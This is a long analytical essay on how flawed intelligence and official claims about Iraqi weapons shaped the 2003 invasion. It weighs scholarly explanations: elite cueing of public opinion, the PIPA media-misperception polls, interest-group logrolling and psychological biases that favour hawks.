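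Powell's account of the mobile laboratories rested on four sources. One was Curveball, whom Powell described as an eyewitness. Another was an Iraqi major whom the DIA had formally labelled a fabricator in May 2002. A DIA officer who knew about the warning attended two of the meetings on the speech but did not realise that the warning concerned one of its sources.

The American who had met Curveball read a draft of the speech shortly before Powell gave it, and sent his doubts about all four sources to the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force. The deputy chief invited him to talk, but wrote that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said", and took the matter no further. The deputy chief later explained that he had inferred from newspapers that war was coming, that nobody had pressured him, and that he believed the CIA's biological weapons analysts already knew of the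 objections. Tenet told the committee that if there were such concerns, somebody should have told Powell.

Powell's audience was not told that analysts disagreed about the photographs he presented. Some showed trucks at a vaccine institute outside Baghdad two days before inspections resumed, and Powell said analysts almost never saw such activity there. Several analysts at the agency that interpreted the pictures thought the traffic was routine. The agency had no procedure for independent review when its analysts disagreed, so only the alarming interpretation reached Powell.

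### What the inspectors reported

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away, so for about four months outsiders could check some of the secret claims. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council on 14 February 2003 that his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites and found no banned weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. He also warned that Iraq had not accounted for many of its old weapons. On 7 March he said that searches for mobile laboratories had found no evidence of banned activity, and that finishing the main disarmament tasks would take months.

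The IAEA made the tubes a priority. At the rocket factory, its inspectors found 13,000 finished rockets made from the older tubes. Many of the remaining tubes had corroded outdoors, which explained why Iraq wanted more and why it had asked for a protective coating. An Iraqi engineer said his ministry had told him to improve the rocket without redesigning it, and that tighter tolerances were almost the only change he could make. The inspectors found that his requests to the ministry matched the orders Iraq then sent to suppliers. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, reported on 7 March that they had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets.

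Kaufmann argues that the information needed to debunk nearly all of the administration's claims was available before the war, both inside and outside the government. The public had that information about the tubes and the Niger documents by 7 March 2003, but not when Congress voted in October 2002.

The CIA responded to the findings about the tubes with papers suggesting that Iraq was fooling the inspectors, and it sent most of these papers only to senior policymakers. When inspectors found no biological weapons work at the vaccine institute, analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. Like Team B in 1976, the analysts did not count a failure to find something as evidence that it was absent, even though this time the searchers had been inside the buildings. The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report.

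### What the searches and inquiries found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country and questioned captured officials. In its main report, published in autumn 2004 under Charles Duelfer, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found no mobile laboratories for biological weapons and judged that the tubes were most likely for rockets. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to make such weapons again once sanctions ended. The intelligence agencies had correctly judged that he was hiding things, but had misidentified them. The group concluded that he had avoided seeming disarmed partly because he feared Iran.

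The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report blamed the agencies, finding that most of the estimate's main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The committee said analysts had shared an assumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes and had interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit it. It found no evidence that officials had pressed them to change their conclusions. The Silberman-Robb commission agreed in March 2005, calling the intelligence community "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reported.

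Neither inquiry had determined whether officials misrepresented what the agencies told them. The Senate committee had postponed that question to a second phase. The commission said its terms of reference did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence, a limit that The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* criticised at the time. For three years, the official record therefore dealt mainly with the analysts' mistakes.

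The committee finished its second phase in 2008. It concluded that intelligence available at the time did not support several specific claims about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. Its verdict on the nuclear programme was milder. A congressional official told the Los Angeles Times (*Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*) that the administration's statements had some support but "didn't convey the disagreements within the intelligence community". Four Republican members called the report a waste of time and accused the Democrats of being selective themselves, in a dissent quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*.

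Britain had gone through a similar process in September 2002, when Tony Blair's government published a dossier saying that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Lord Butler's review in 2004 found that the dossier should not have included this claim without explaining which weapons it meant, and that the dossier as a whole had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified. Butler found no deliberate distortion, and he considered the British claim about African uranium well founded because it did not depend on the forged documents. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented its judgments about Iraqi weapons "with a certainty that was not justified".

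### The dispute over causes

Kaufmann blames officials. He writes that they chose their policy first and then picked intelligence to promote it, which they could do because they controlled the agencies. The history of the tubes supports much of this. Rice called them suitable only for nuclear weapons programmes, which went beyond what the agencies jointly concluded three weeks later. Cheney had announced in August 2002 that Saddam had resumed his nuclear efforts, before the agencies had jointly made that judgment.

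But Kaufmann goes too far when he writes that the errors "did not result from mistakes by U.S. intelligence agencies". The CIA misreported Zippe's measurements in a classified paper in July 2001. Its analysts also approved the Niger claim and believed Curveball. An official who repeated the NIE accurately would still have told the public that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Robert Jervis argues that such mistakes mattered more than political pressure. He says analysts began with a plausible belief about Saddam, formed partly by his earlier deceptions, and did not notice how much of their case depended on it. With better analysis, they would have been less certain, but would probably still have concluded that Iraq had some programmes. The dates support him, since the CIA reached its view of the tubes five months before the attacks of 11 September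 2001, and Curveball had persuaded the agencies while Clinton was president. Foreign intelligence services whose governments opposed the war also thought that Iraq probably had banned weapons.

Jervis also points out that the agencies resisted pressure where it was strongest, over Saddam's supposed alliance with al-Qaeda. In August 2002 Pentagon officials briefed Tenet on their case that the alliance existed. Although he agreed to delay a CIA paper while analysts met the officials, he told the Senate committee that he "didn't think much of" the briefing. But the CIA had published an earlier paper on the subject over the objections of its own Middle East analysts, after its deputy director for intelligence asked for one that would "lean far forward".

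Joshua Rovner, in *Fixing the Facts* (2011), gives politics a larger role. He argues that leaders who have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy have a strong reason to get the intelligence agencies to agree with it, because the agencies' support helps them persuade everyone else. His argument fits the change in the agencies' judgments in 2002. Before that autumn, the agencies had said that Iraq could have biological weapons and did not appear to have restarted its nuclear programme. In October they said that Iraq had biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although much of the evidence was old. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says that the shift "suggests, but does not prove", undue influence.

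The Senate committee found no pressure on analysts, but this is weaker evidence against Rovner than it looks. Its staff asked analysts whether anyone had made them change a judgment, and they said no. Analysts who soften a doubt because they expect nobody to listen may not think they were pressured. A DIA analyst told the staff that people generally understood which assessments civilians at the Pentagon would welcome, but he could give no example of this affecting work on Iraq. Jessica Mathews, in a statement published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), thought the committee was "denying the obvious". She pointed to senior officials' demands for raw intelligence and to the Pentagon's separate intelligence cell.

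Some of the other evidence for pressure is less useful than it first appears. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlighted two CIA analysts who lost their posts for "causing waves" about Curveball, which the Silberman-Robb report mentioned only at the end of its chapter on Iraq. They lost their posts after the invasion, so the episode shows that dissent could harm an analyst's career but cannot explain the estimate. Slate's *The Big Idea* uses the tubes to argue that politicisation was obvious. The tubes are a poor example of pressure on analysts, because the CIA reached its conclusion about them so early, but a much better example of officials hiding a disagreement.

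Frank Harvey disputes the belief that the administration's deception explains the war. In *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011), he concludes that Al Gore would probably have followed much the same path if he had won the 2000 election. Leading Democrats also thought that Saddam had banned weapons, and many had supported confronting him in the 1990s. Their statements from 1998 are better evidence of this than their speeches in autumn 2002, which they gave after hearing the administration's case and reading the same estimate. Harvey's argument is hard to test because nobody can observe a Gore presidency. Even if he is right, the white paper left out the Air Force's dissent and did not identify the experts who had doubted the claim about the tubes.

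## How leaders' claims move press and public opinion

Almost nobody outside the government could check the 2002 white paper on Iraq against the intelligence behind it. Most Americans heard its claims from politicians and reporters and had to decide whom to believe. People usually form views on unfamiliar issues by following leaders and experts they trust, which political scientists call elite cueing.

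### How a cue works

The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known account of how leaders' claims move public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People first receive a message, then accept or resist it. Those who follow politics receive many more messages. Most people resist a message only if they can tell that it conflicts with their loyalties, which they can do quickly when it carries a party label. When a pollster later asks for an opinion, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind, usually recent ones.

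People depend especially on cues when they judge foreign threats. They can look at a receipt to check whether food prices have risen, but they have no similar way to check whether Iraq is building a bomb.

Suppose that 80 per cent of attentive people and 20 per cent of inattentive people hear a president's warning. If the leaders of both parties repeat it, three-quarters of those who hear it accept it, whichever party they support. The warning then alarms 60 per cent of attentive people and 15 per cent of inattentive people. If the opposition's leaders reject the warning, perhaps only a tenth of their supporters who hear it will accept it. It then alarms only 8 per cent of the opposition's attentive supporters and 2 per cent of its inattentive ones, while the figures for the president's supporters stay at 60 and 15 per cent.

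Zaller's theory therefore predicts that people who follow the news closely will be the most alarmed when leaders agree and the most divided by party when leaders disagree. He found both patterns in opinion on the Vietnam War. Early in the war, well-informed liberals and conservatives both tended to support it, but by 1970 they had split, as politicians had.

Adam Berinsky applied the same idea to American wars in *In Time of War* (2009), arguing that disagreement between party leaders explains public opinion better than events on the battlefield do. The Iraq War is an awkward case for this argument. Mueller (2018), in *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat in International Politics*, points out that Democratic leaders in Congress strongly opposed war with Iraq in 1991, but mostly kept quiet or supported it in 2002. If voters followed their own leaders, the gap between Democratic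 and Republican voters should have been wider in 1991, but it was far wider the second time. Berinsky answers that one prominent leader is enough, because Democrats who distrusted President Bush could treat his support for the war as a reason to oppose it. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because someone has to specify in advance whether voters will follow their own side or react against the other.

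### Kaufmann's five reasons

Kaufmann gives five reasons why debate failed to correct the claims about Iraq. One is that the administration shifted the debate to whether Saddam Hussein would attack Americans directly or arm terrorists to do it, rather than try to win the existing argument about containment. Before 2002, American policymakers had mostly discussed Iraq as a danger to its neighbours, and most thought the United States could contain it. Condoleezza Rice wrote in 2000 that Iraq could never use weapons of mass destruction because doing so would bring "national obliteration".

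The theory behind this comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow and the political scientist William Riker. Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no voting rule that meets a few basic fairness conditions can always turn individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. Riker showed how politicians exploit this by raising a new issue that splits an existing majority. Suppose 60 of 100 voters want to contain Iraq because they think that keeps its neighbours safe enough, and 40 want to invade. Then 25 of the 60 come to fear an Iraqi attack on an American city, and care more about that. Support for invasion rises to 65, even though those 25 still think containment protects Iraq's neighbours.

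Kaufmann's historical example is slavery. Between 1800 and 1856 the party of commerce and industry, under its various names, won only two of fifteen presidential elections. It started winning when slavery replaced economic policy as the main issue and split northern and southern Democrats. In 2002 the new issue was also hard to contest, because politicians risked looking weak if they said that a foreign dictator might not want to attack America. Kaufmann could not find any poll question about whether Hussein could be deterred.

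His second reason was the government's control of intelligence, which let officials choose which facts reached the debate. Hussein Kamel had run Iraq's weapons programmes before defecting in 1995. Officials quoted him on how Iraq had lied to inspectors, but did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons.

Kaufmann also stresses the president's authority. Congress, the courts, unions and churches can compete with the White House for the public's trust in domestic debates, but it has no rival of equal standing in foreign policy. In a December 2002 Gallup poll, Americans said by 52 to 36 per cent that they would trust the administration over international inspectors. Days before the invasion, Vice President Cheney said that the head of the nuclear inspectorate "frankly is wrong", although Kaufmann finds that the inspectorate had a better record on Iraq than its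 more alarmist critics. Authority also helped officials suggest things they did not quite say, as when Bush asked Americans in his 2003 State of the Union address to imagine the September 11 hijackers "this time armed by Saddam Hussein".

The press and the political opposition mostly failed to challenge these claims. Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting, a left-leaning media-monitoring group, counted the people quoted in Iraq stories on four American networks' evening news between 30 January and 12 February 2003. More than half of the 393 were US officials. Only 17 per cent expressed scepticism about the policy, and most of those were foreign officials. Sceptical Americans made up 4 per cent, and half of them were passers-by. Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council fell in that fortnight and must have raised the share of officials, but this was also when viewers most needed to hear someone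 question the speech.

Kaufmann thinks reporters may have feared losing access to officials, and editors may have judged that their audiences did not want complicated criticism of national policy. Reporters also like to build a controversy around prominent people, and few were available. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, but according to Kaufmann, none questioned the administration's claims about Hussein's intentions or his nuclear programme. The National Interest's *Democrats and the Iraq War* adds that Democrats remembered opposing the successful war of 1991 and wanted the vote finished well before the November elections. Few members of Congress read the intelligence estimate. The press and the Democrats made it easier for each other to stay silent, since reporters had no leading Democrat to quote and Democrats saw little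 in the news to encourage them.

The last of the five factors is the shock of September 11, which made an attack by another enemy easier to imagine. Kaufmann is unsure whether the Iraq war would have happened without it. The other four are permanent features of American politics, so he thinks debate could fail in the same way again.

### What the polls show

Americans largely accepted the administration's picture of Iraq. In late 2002, Kaufmann reports, between 70 and 90 per cent thought Hussein would eventually attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction, and between 45 and 66 per cent believed he had helped the September 11 attackers. In a Fox News poll that September, 69 per cent thought Iraq already had nuclear weapons, which none of the intelligence agencies claimed. Between February and April 2004, after a year of fruitless searching, 57 per cent still believed Iraq had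 possessed banned weapons before the war.

These beliefs were widespread, but that does not prove the administration created them. Kaufmann's earliest poll on the September 11 link dates from August 2002, when the campaign for war was only starting.

His figures show that support for an invasion fell from 74 per cent in November 2001 to about 50 per cent by August 2002, then rose to 66 per cent in March 2003. Support for invading without the United Nations or allies rose from 20 per cent in June 2002 to 45 per cent in August and 55 per cent in March 2003.

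Mueller looks at much the same period and finds hardly any change in public opinion. He starts in early 2001, when 55 per cent already favoured sending ground troops to remove Hussein. Support jumped after September 11, then fell back to its earlier level. During the administration's campaign it stayed within four points of 55 per cent, except for a brief rise to 63 per cent around Powell's speech and a final rise that Mueller attributes to people rallying behind troops about to fight.

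The two accounts differ mainly in the start and end dates they use. Kaufmann measures his 16-point rise from the month when support was lowest to a poll taken days before the invasion. Mueller's reading is more convincing for support in general, but it explains the 35-point rise in support for going to war without allies less well. Some of that rise may come from differences in question wording, since Kaufmann drew on polls by more than one organisation.

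Even in February 2003, most Americans were willing to let the inspectors continue, although most also believed Iraq was a threat. *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War* (Kull, Ramsay and Lewis, 2003) cites a CBS News poll in which only 31 per cent thought Iraq was such a clear danger that the United States had to act immediately. Twice as many wanted to wait for UN approval. Kaufmann therefore overstates the campaign's success when he writes that it convinced a majority that only preventive war could deal with so immediate a threat.

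### Where people got their news

Kull and colleagues at the University of Maryland wanted to know why support for the war held up after the searches found nothing. They ran seven polls with 8,634 respondents between January and September 2003. A polling company had recruited its panel by dialling random telephone numbers and had given the members internet access, so the sample was not limited to people already online.

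The main analysis uses the last three polls, from June to September, with 3,334 respondents. The polls covered three plainly false beliefs: that the United States had found clear evidence in Iraq that Hussein worked closely with al-Qaeda, that it had found weapons of mass destruction there, and that most people in the world had favoured the war. Of the 1,362 people who were asked all three questions, 60 per cent held at least one of these beliefs. The results varied widely by respondents' main source of news. In the table, the public broadcasters are the television network PBS and the radio network NPR.

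| Main news source | Evidence of al-Qaeda link found | Weapons found | World favoured the war | At least one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 67% | 33% | 35% | 80% |
| CBS | 56% | 23% | 28% | 71% |
| ABC | 45% | 19% | 27% | 61% |
| CNN | 48% | 20% | 24% | 55% |
| NBC | 49% | 20% | 20% | 55% |
| Newspapers and magazines | 40% | 17% | 17% | 47% |
| Public broadcasters | 16% | 11% | 5% | 23% |

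Fox viewers may have held these mistaken beliefs because they supported Bush, not because of what they watched. Nieman Reports' *The Press and Public Misperceptions About the Iraq War* explains how the researchers tried to test this. If political bias were the only cause, people with the same politics should make the same mistakes wherever they get their news. The researchers therefore compared respondents while holding constant their age, sex, income, education, party, voting intention and attention to the news. Intending to vote for Bush was the best predictor of a mistaken belief, but the source of news still mattered. Fox viewers had 2.1 times the odds of holding at least one of the beliefs, and CBS viewers 2.3 times. For someone who would otherwise have had an even chance, odds of 2.1 to 1 mean a chance of about 68 per cent.

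Conservative loyalty is a poor explanation for the CBS result, because the network had a liberal reputation. Kull and colleagues point to a count of people quoted during the war, in which 81 per cent of Fox's sources and 77 per cent of CBS's supported the war, compared with 65 per cent of NBC's.

Overall, people who followed the news closely were as likely to be mistaken as those who did not, which would be surprising if the mistakes came from ignorance. Among Fox viewers, 42 per cent of those who did not follow the news from Iraq at all believed that investigators had found evidence of a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, compared with 80 per cent of those who followed it very closely. Among readers of newspapers and magazines, the share fell with attention, from 49 per cent to 32. Zaller's theory would predict something like this, since attentive people take in more of what their chosen source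 reports. In the full statistical analysis, though, attention made a difference only among Fox viewers.

These figures do not prove that the networks caused the mistakes. Two Bush voters of the same age and income may choose different channels because one of them already believes in the al-Qaeda link. Only 91 respondents relied mainly on public broadcasters, so the figures in the last row are rough. The main polls took place after the invasion, so they do not show what persuaded people before it.

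The same problem affects the study's other striking result. Only 23 per cent of people with none of the three beliefs supported the decision to go to war, compared with 53 per cent of people with one, 78 per cent with two and 86 per cent with all three. People may have supported the war because they thought troops had found weapons, or they may equally have supported it first and then assumed that troops had found them.

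News coverage could mislead people even when reporters got every fact right. On 30 May 2003 Bush said of Iraq's banned weapons, "We found them", and the *Washington Post* put his claim in a front-page headline. He was referring to two trailers that turned out to be for filling weather balloons. Kull and colleagues add that the press reports possible discoveries but usually doesn't report a failure to find anything. Someone who read only the headlines would have seen a series of possible discoveries and seldom learned that they had proved false.

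### Krebs's reply

Krebs and Kaufmann (2005), in *Selling the Market Short?*, disagree about how much the president was responsible for Americans' belief in the case for war. Daniel Nexon quotes Krebs in Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005). Krebs argues that September 11 had prepared Americans to believe the case, and that the powers of the presidency mattered little. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, and frightened people focus more on what is possible than on what is probable. The administration itself considered an Iraqi attack on an American city unlikely, but Americans could picture one after September 11.

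Krebs attributes the Democrats' silence to "rhetorical coercion", meaning that no reply would have worked. If they called Hussein a minor figure, they contradicted years of policy that both parties had supported. If they said the United States could deter him, they had to explain away his supposed link to al-Qaeda. If they doubted that he was building a bomb, their listeners would still worry that he might be. If they said al-Qaeda should come first, the administration could answer that the war in Iraq would be quick and the country could do both.

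In his original article, Kaufmann weighs September 11 differently. The attacks made Americans afraid, but the most direct response would have been to concentrate on al-Qaeda, which had carried them out. He thinks the president's authority helped turn that fear towards Iraq. He also reasons that if officials could use September 11 against a country that had nothing to do with it, they could probably use other shocks too.

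Nexon finds Krebs largely persuasive but warns that his argument could become circular, treating the opposition's failure as proof that it could not have succeeded. Two studies that Mueller describes help avoid this problem because they examine places where people did hear the case against the war. Stanley Feldman and his colleagues found that some American newspapers printed much more of that case than others, and that well-informed Democrats and independents who read it there were less likely to support the invasion, while Republicans were unmoved. Matthew Baum and Philip Potter found that opposition was generally strongest in countries where parties and the media spread the anti-war argument most effectively. Sceptical readers may have preferred sceptical newspapers, so neither study is conclusive. But both support Kaufmann by suggesting that the arguments Krebs considers hopeless could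 persuade some people.

### Whether leaders lead or follow

Mueller doubts that leaders can do much to move opinion on prominent issues. He compares them to shopkeepers who put fears on a shelf and let the public decide which to buy, and most never sell. Americans have shown little interest in warnings about genetically modified food, for example. In 2005 Bush campaigned hard to reform Social Security, the state pension, but support for the idea fell as he campaigned.

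Terrorism is his main case. The share of Americans who named it as the country's most important problem rose from zero on 10 September 2001 to 46 per cent two days later, and no leader had to persuade them. At the end of that year, about 40 per cent worried that they or a relative might become a victim, and about as many still did more than a decade later, although officials had toned down their warnings. Fear of communists inside the United States had lasted similarly. About 40 per cent of the public thought them a great danger in 1954, and 30 per cent still did in the mid-1970s, after the press had stopped writing about them.

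The communist example is good evidence that a fear can outlive the cues that fed it. It is weaker evidence about where the fear came from, since politicians had spent years warning about communists before 1954. The terrorism case also does not properly test whether leaders could have calmed the public. President Obama wanted to point out that more Americans die from falls in the bath than from terrorism, but his advisers stopped him because they feared he would seem insensitive.

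The evidence is more mixed for ISIS, the militant group that seized the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014. Senators and a former CIA director warned about the group, yet only 17 per cent of Americans wanted to send ground troops. Support passed 40 per cent after ISIS broadcast the beheadings of American hostages, so the videos clearly moved opinion more than the warnings had. But by 2016, 77 per cent of Americans thought ISIS was a serious threat to the existence or survival of the United States. The videos could not have shown them that, but Senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham had been calling the group an existential threat since the summer of 2014.

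Syria is Mueller's best example of leaders failing to persuade the public. In 2013 Obama proposed bombing the country after a chemical attack, and the leaders of both parties in Congress backed him. The evidence included photographs of dead children, but most Americans still opposed even a limited strike. The public also heard dissent, because many ordinary members of Congress spoke against the strike. Even so, a simple theory that people take their cues from leaders would not have predicted such a one-sided result.

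Both wars with Iraq show that a president may have little need to persuade anyone. George H. W. Bush argued throughout the autumn of 1990 for a war to free Kuwait, but support barely changed. But more people came to see war as inevitable, and he could order troops into battle. After the victory, 76 per cent recalled preferring war to sanctions, though only about half had said so beforehand.

Mueller's theory has the same weakness that Nexon sees in Krebs's. It fits any outcome if we judge whether a warning struck a chord by whether it succeeded. Experiments can provide better evidence, because the researcher chooses the message and decides at random who receives it. Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza tested cues from leaders on three policies. People moved towards the leaders' position on one policy and away from it on another, and they did not move on the third. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder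 edited news broadcasts to draw attention to a particular problem. People who watched them then cared more about that problem and were much more likely to list it among the country's most important. So there is better evidence that leaders and the press can change what people worry about than that they can change what people want done. Kaufmann's account of Iraq depends mainly on the first effect, because he thinks the administration won by changing the subject.

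### Agreement and division over China

Americans' opinion of China has worsened quickly. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reports that the share with an unfavourable view rose from 35 per cent in 2005 to 82 per cent in 2022. In a separate Gallup series, the unfavourable share stayed between 45 and 59 per cent from 1989 to 2018, then reached 84 per cent in 2023. The rise fits Zaller's theory, since the Trump and Biden administrations both described China as a leading rival. But it also overlapped with the pandemic, so the timing doesn't show how much of the rise was due to leaders and how much to events.

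In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) argue that Americans agree about China much less than politicians suppose. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,931 members of the public and 1,270 foreign policy experts, including 255 people who had held senior posts under the previous three presidents. They asked them to rate, from 0 to 6, how much China's Belt and Road Initiative, which builds ports, railways and pipelines abroad, threatened American interests. The former officials rated the threat about a point higher than academics, think-tank researchers or the public did. Security specialists were more worried than other experts, and East Asia specialists were less worried, so a government could get a different answer by choosing different advisers, as the US government had with Team B.

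Republicans were more worried than Democrats in every group, by 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 among the former officials. This fits Zaller's theory, which predicts that party divisions will be widest among people who follow politics most closely, such as officials. The gap among the public may also be smaller because people who had barely heard of the Belt and Road picked a number near the middle. The question concerned only one Chinese programme, and someone could be unworried about railways in Africa but alarmed about Taiwan.

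Lin and Ralston built an experiment into the survey. Some respondents read that China's foreign minister had defended the programme by pointing to African debts that China was writing off. This lowered the think-tank researchers' scores by half a point. Others read that he had called criticism of the programme hypocritical because the United States invests in Africa too. This raised the scores of the public and the former officials by about a quarter of a point. None of his arguments reassured the former officials, who were the most worried to begin with.

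Rosenberg considers what leaders gain and lose by appealing to fear, whether they exaggerate the danger or believe in it. Such an appeal may unite the country, win votes, rally allies, or get a bill through Congress. Sometimes the bill has little to do with the threat. After Sputnik, Eisenhower's administration and its allies in Congress won federal money for schools and universities by naming their bill the National Defense Education Act. In 2018 a Republican congressman who had entered politics to abolish foreign aid voted for a new development agency because it would compete with China.

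National unity is the least reliable of these benefits. One study Rosenberg cites found that a foreign threat may raise a president's popularity for only a week or two. Another found that a threat reduces party divisions when it is vivid and politicians on both sides describe it the same way, much as Zaller's theory would predict. People who agree about a threat also do not necessarily want to fight. In a 2023 poll, 78 per cent of Americans wanted their leaders to concentrate on avoiding a war with China, and 22 per cent on preparing for one.

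Leaders who stir up fear of a rival have less control over the harm that follows, because other people can use the same fear. Anti-Asian hate crimes rose by 339 per cent in 2021, after Trump had blamed China for the pandemic. Allies may refuse to take sides, and the rival may arm itself in response. Leaders can also come under pressure to adopt policies they oppose. In 1947 President Truman won money for Greece and Turkey by warning that communism was a global danger. Republicans then asked why he was doing so little against the communists in China. Truman thought that aid to the Chinese Nationalists would be "pouring money down a rat hole", but he approved it in 1948 to protect his plans for rebuilding Europe. His State Department planners had recommended sending "the minimum aid necessary to satisfy American public opinion".

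## Who gains from exaggeration and why people believe it

People may exaggerate a foreign danger because they gain from doing so or because they sincerely misjudge it, and many start with one reason and end up with both. Some scholars study the groups that benefit from a threat, while others study the mistakes that lead honest people to fear a rival too much.

### Groups that trade support

Great powers of the industrial age repeatedly harmed themselves by expanding too far, Germany and Japan worst of all. In *Myths of Empire*, Snyder blames the belief that a state can be safe only if it expands, which leaders held even when expansion was clearly making their states less safe. He traces this belief to domestic coalitions of armed services, colonial lobbies and industries, each with a narrow interest in weapons, territory or economic self-sufficiency. These groups supported one another's demands,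 a practice called logrolling, and told the public that the whole package was necessary for national survival.

In a hypothetical country, the navy wants a fleet to face a western rival, the army wants to fortify the eastern border, and a settlers' league wants a colony in the south. Each group gains 10 from its own project and loses 3 from each of the others, through higher taxes and new enemies. If the groups voted on one project at a time, each project would lose by two votes to one. If they vote on all three together, every group gains a net 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. The country then has three new enemies, although no group wanted more than one. Kelly (2012), in *China & Snyder’s “Myths of Empire” (1)*, adds that the groups' combined demands produce a more hostile ideology than any one of them wants.

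Coalitions defend such packages with a few standard arguments, including the domino theory, which holds that one small loss will lead to many others. In 1898 Britain and France nearly went to war over Fashoda, a remote outpost on the Upper Nile. The British feared that French explorers there would dam the river, the dam would ruin Egypt's economy, the Egyptians would revolt, Britain would lose the Suez Canal, India would mutiny, and the British economy would collapse. Even if each step had a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all six was one in 64. Snyder thinks none of the steps was plausible.

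These groups also controlled information that their critics needed. Snyder (2003), in *Imperial Temptations*, reports that before the First World War the German army and navy kept secret the documents revealing large gaps in their plans. In imperial Japan, a civilian planning board pointed out contradictions in the militarists' arguments. The government thanked the board's experts for their analysis and then fired them.

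Self-interest alone does not easily explain why groups continue with a policy that is ruining them. Snyder argues that they, or their successors, come to believe their own arguments. Kaiser Wilhelm's ministers knew they were manipulating the public, but the next generation of German nationalists believed what it had heard. Van Evera calls this "blowback".

### Why few people object

Snyder's worst cases were countries where a few powerful groups dominated politics. Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter published by the Cato Institute, argues that American power makes exaggeration easier, even though open debate and many competing groups ought to make Americans harder to mislead. Geography, wealth and nuclear weapons protect Americans so well that a foolish foreign policy rarely endangers them at home, whereas a similar mistake by Europeans a century ago could lead to their conquest. Most Americans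 pay for such a policy only through slightly higher taxes or public debt, and since the draft ended, the Americans killed in war have all been volunteers.

The benefits of an ambitious foreign policy, by contrast, go mainly to a few groups. Suppose the government of a country with 100 million adults plans to spend $2 billion on a radar system, or $20 per adult. Each adult gets $10 worth of safety from it, so the ordinary citizen loses $10. The 10,000 people who work for the supplier share $500 million in extra income, or $50,000 each, but the country as a whole still loses $500 million.

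Few citizens will spend a weekend studying radar to save $10, especially when one vote is unlikely to change the decision. The supplier's workers could spend $50 million on studies and lobbying by giving up a tenth of their gains. If citizens value the radar in proportion to the threat, the workers only have to convince them that a real threat is a little more than twice its actual size for the system to seem worth its price.

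Friedman uses this reasoning to predict which threats governments will take seriously.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits are widely spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs are widely spread** | Expensive, aggressive policy | Indifference |
| **Costs fall on a few** | Public dispute and a balanced response | Little response |

Men likely to face the draft during the Vietnam War learned more about it and were more likely to oppose it, which supports his point about costs.

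Friedman expects government agencies to emphasise the threats that suit the work they already do, as the Air Force did during the missile gap. The Coast Guard might say little about terrorism if fighting it would take ships away from harbour patrols. Members of Congress often join defence committees because of a base or factory in their district, and they rarely question the threats that justify spending in other districts. Think-tank analysts may want government jobs or Pentagon contracts. Presidents usually repeat what the agencies say because overruling them takes time and political support.

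The Army, Navy and Air Force could expose one another's exaggerations, but each gains more by arguing for a bigger total defence budget, because each service's share has stayed roughly constant since the Kennedy administration. The Army and Navy gave their low estimates of Soviet missiles just before this custom began. Friedman expects more disagreement when budgets shrink.

He also expects fears to outlast the dangers that caused them, because an agency has even more reason to warn about its enemy when that enemy is weakening.

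Friedman thinks countries misjudge threats mainly because their leaders deceive them. He suspects that scholars prefer to blame honest misperception because they can then recommend better analysis, which threatens no powerful agency. He may be right, but his chapter shows who gains from a threat more convincingly than it shows that they exaggerate it for that reason. A senator with a shipyard in her state may warn about a foreign navy because of the shipyard, because she has studied the navy, or both.

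### Biases that favour hawks

In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon explain how people can exaggerate a threat without meaning to. They argue that when a leader listens to a hawk and a dove, seven common errors of judgment make the hawk more persuasive than he deserves to be.

The **fundamental attribution error** is the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character while overlooking their circumstances. In one experiment, the psychologists Jones and Harris asked people to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guess what the writers really thought. Readers tended to assume that the writers meant what they wrote, even when they knew the writers hadn't chosen their side. But when someone they dislike behaves well, people put it down to circumstances. A hawk can therefore treat a rival's threats as a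 sign of its true nature and its concessions as forced, and seem right either way. Team B treated Soviet caution in much the same way. Thinking for longer may make the error worse. In one computer game, players who spent several minutes imagining the others' motives were more likely to distrust them.

The **illusion of transparency** leads people to overestimate how well others can read their intentions. In 1950, American-led forces in Korea advanced towards the Chinese border. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought China had no reason to feel threatened. But China had warned that it would fight, and it sent almost 800,000 troops. A leader who thinks his peaceful intentions are obvious is likely to see a frightened response as aggression.

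**Pseudo-certainty** means treating something as certain when it depends on an earlier event that may not happen. In one experiment, people had a 25 per cent chance of reaching the second stage of a game, where they would get either $30 for sure or an 80 per cent chance of $45. They had to choose between the two before the game began, and 74 per cent chose the $30. Only 42 per cent chose the $30 when the same choice was presented in a single step, as a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45.

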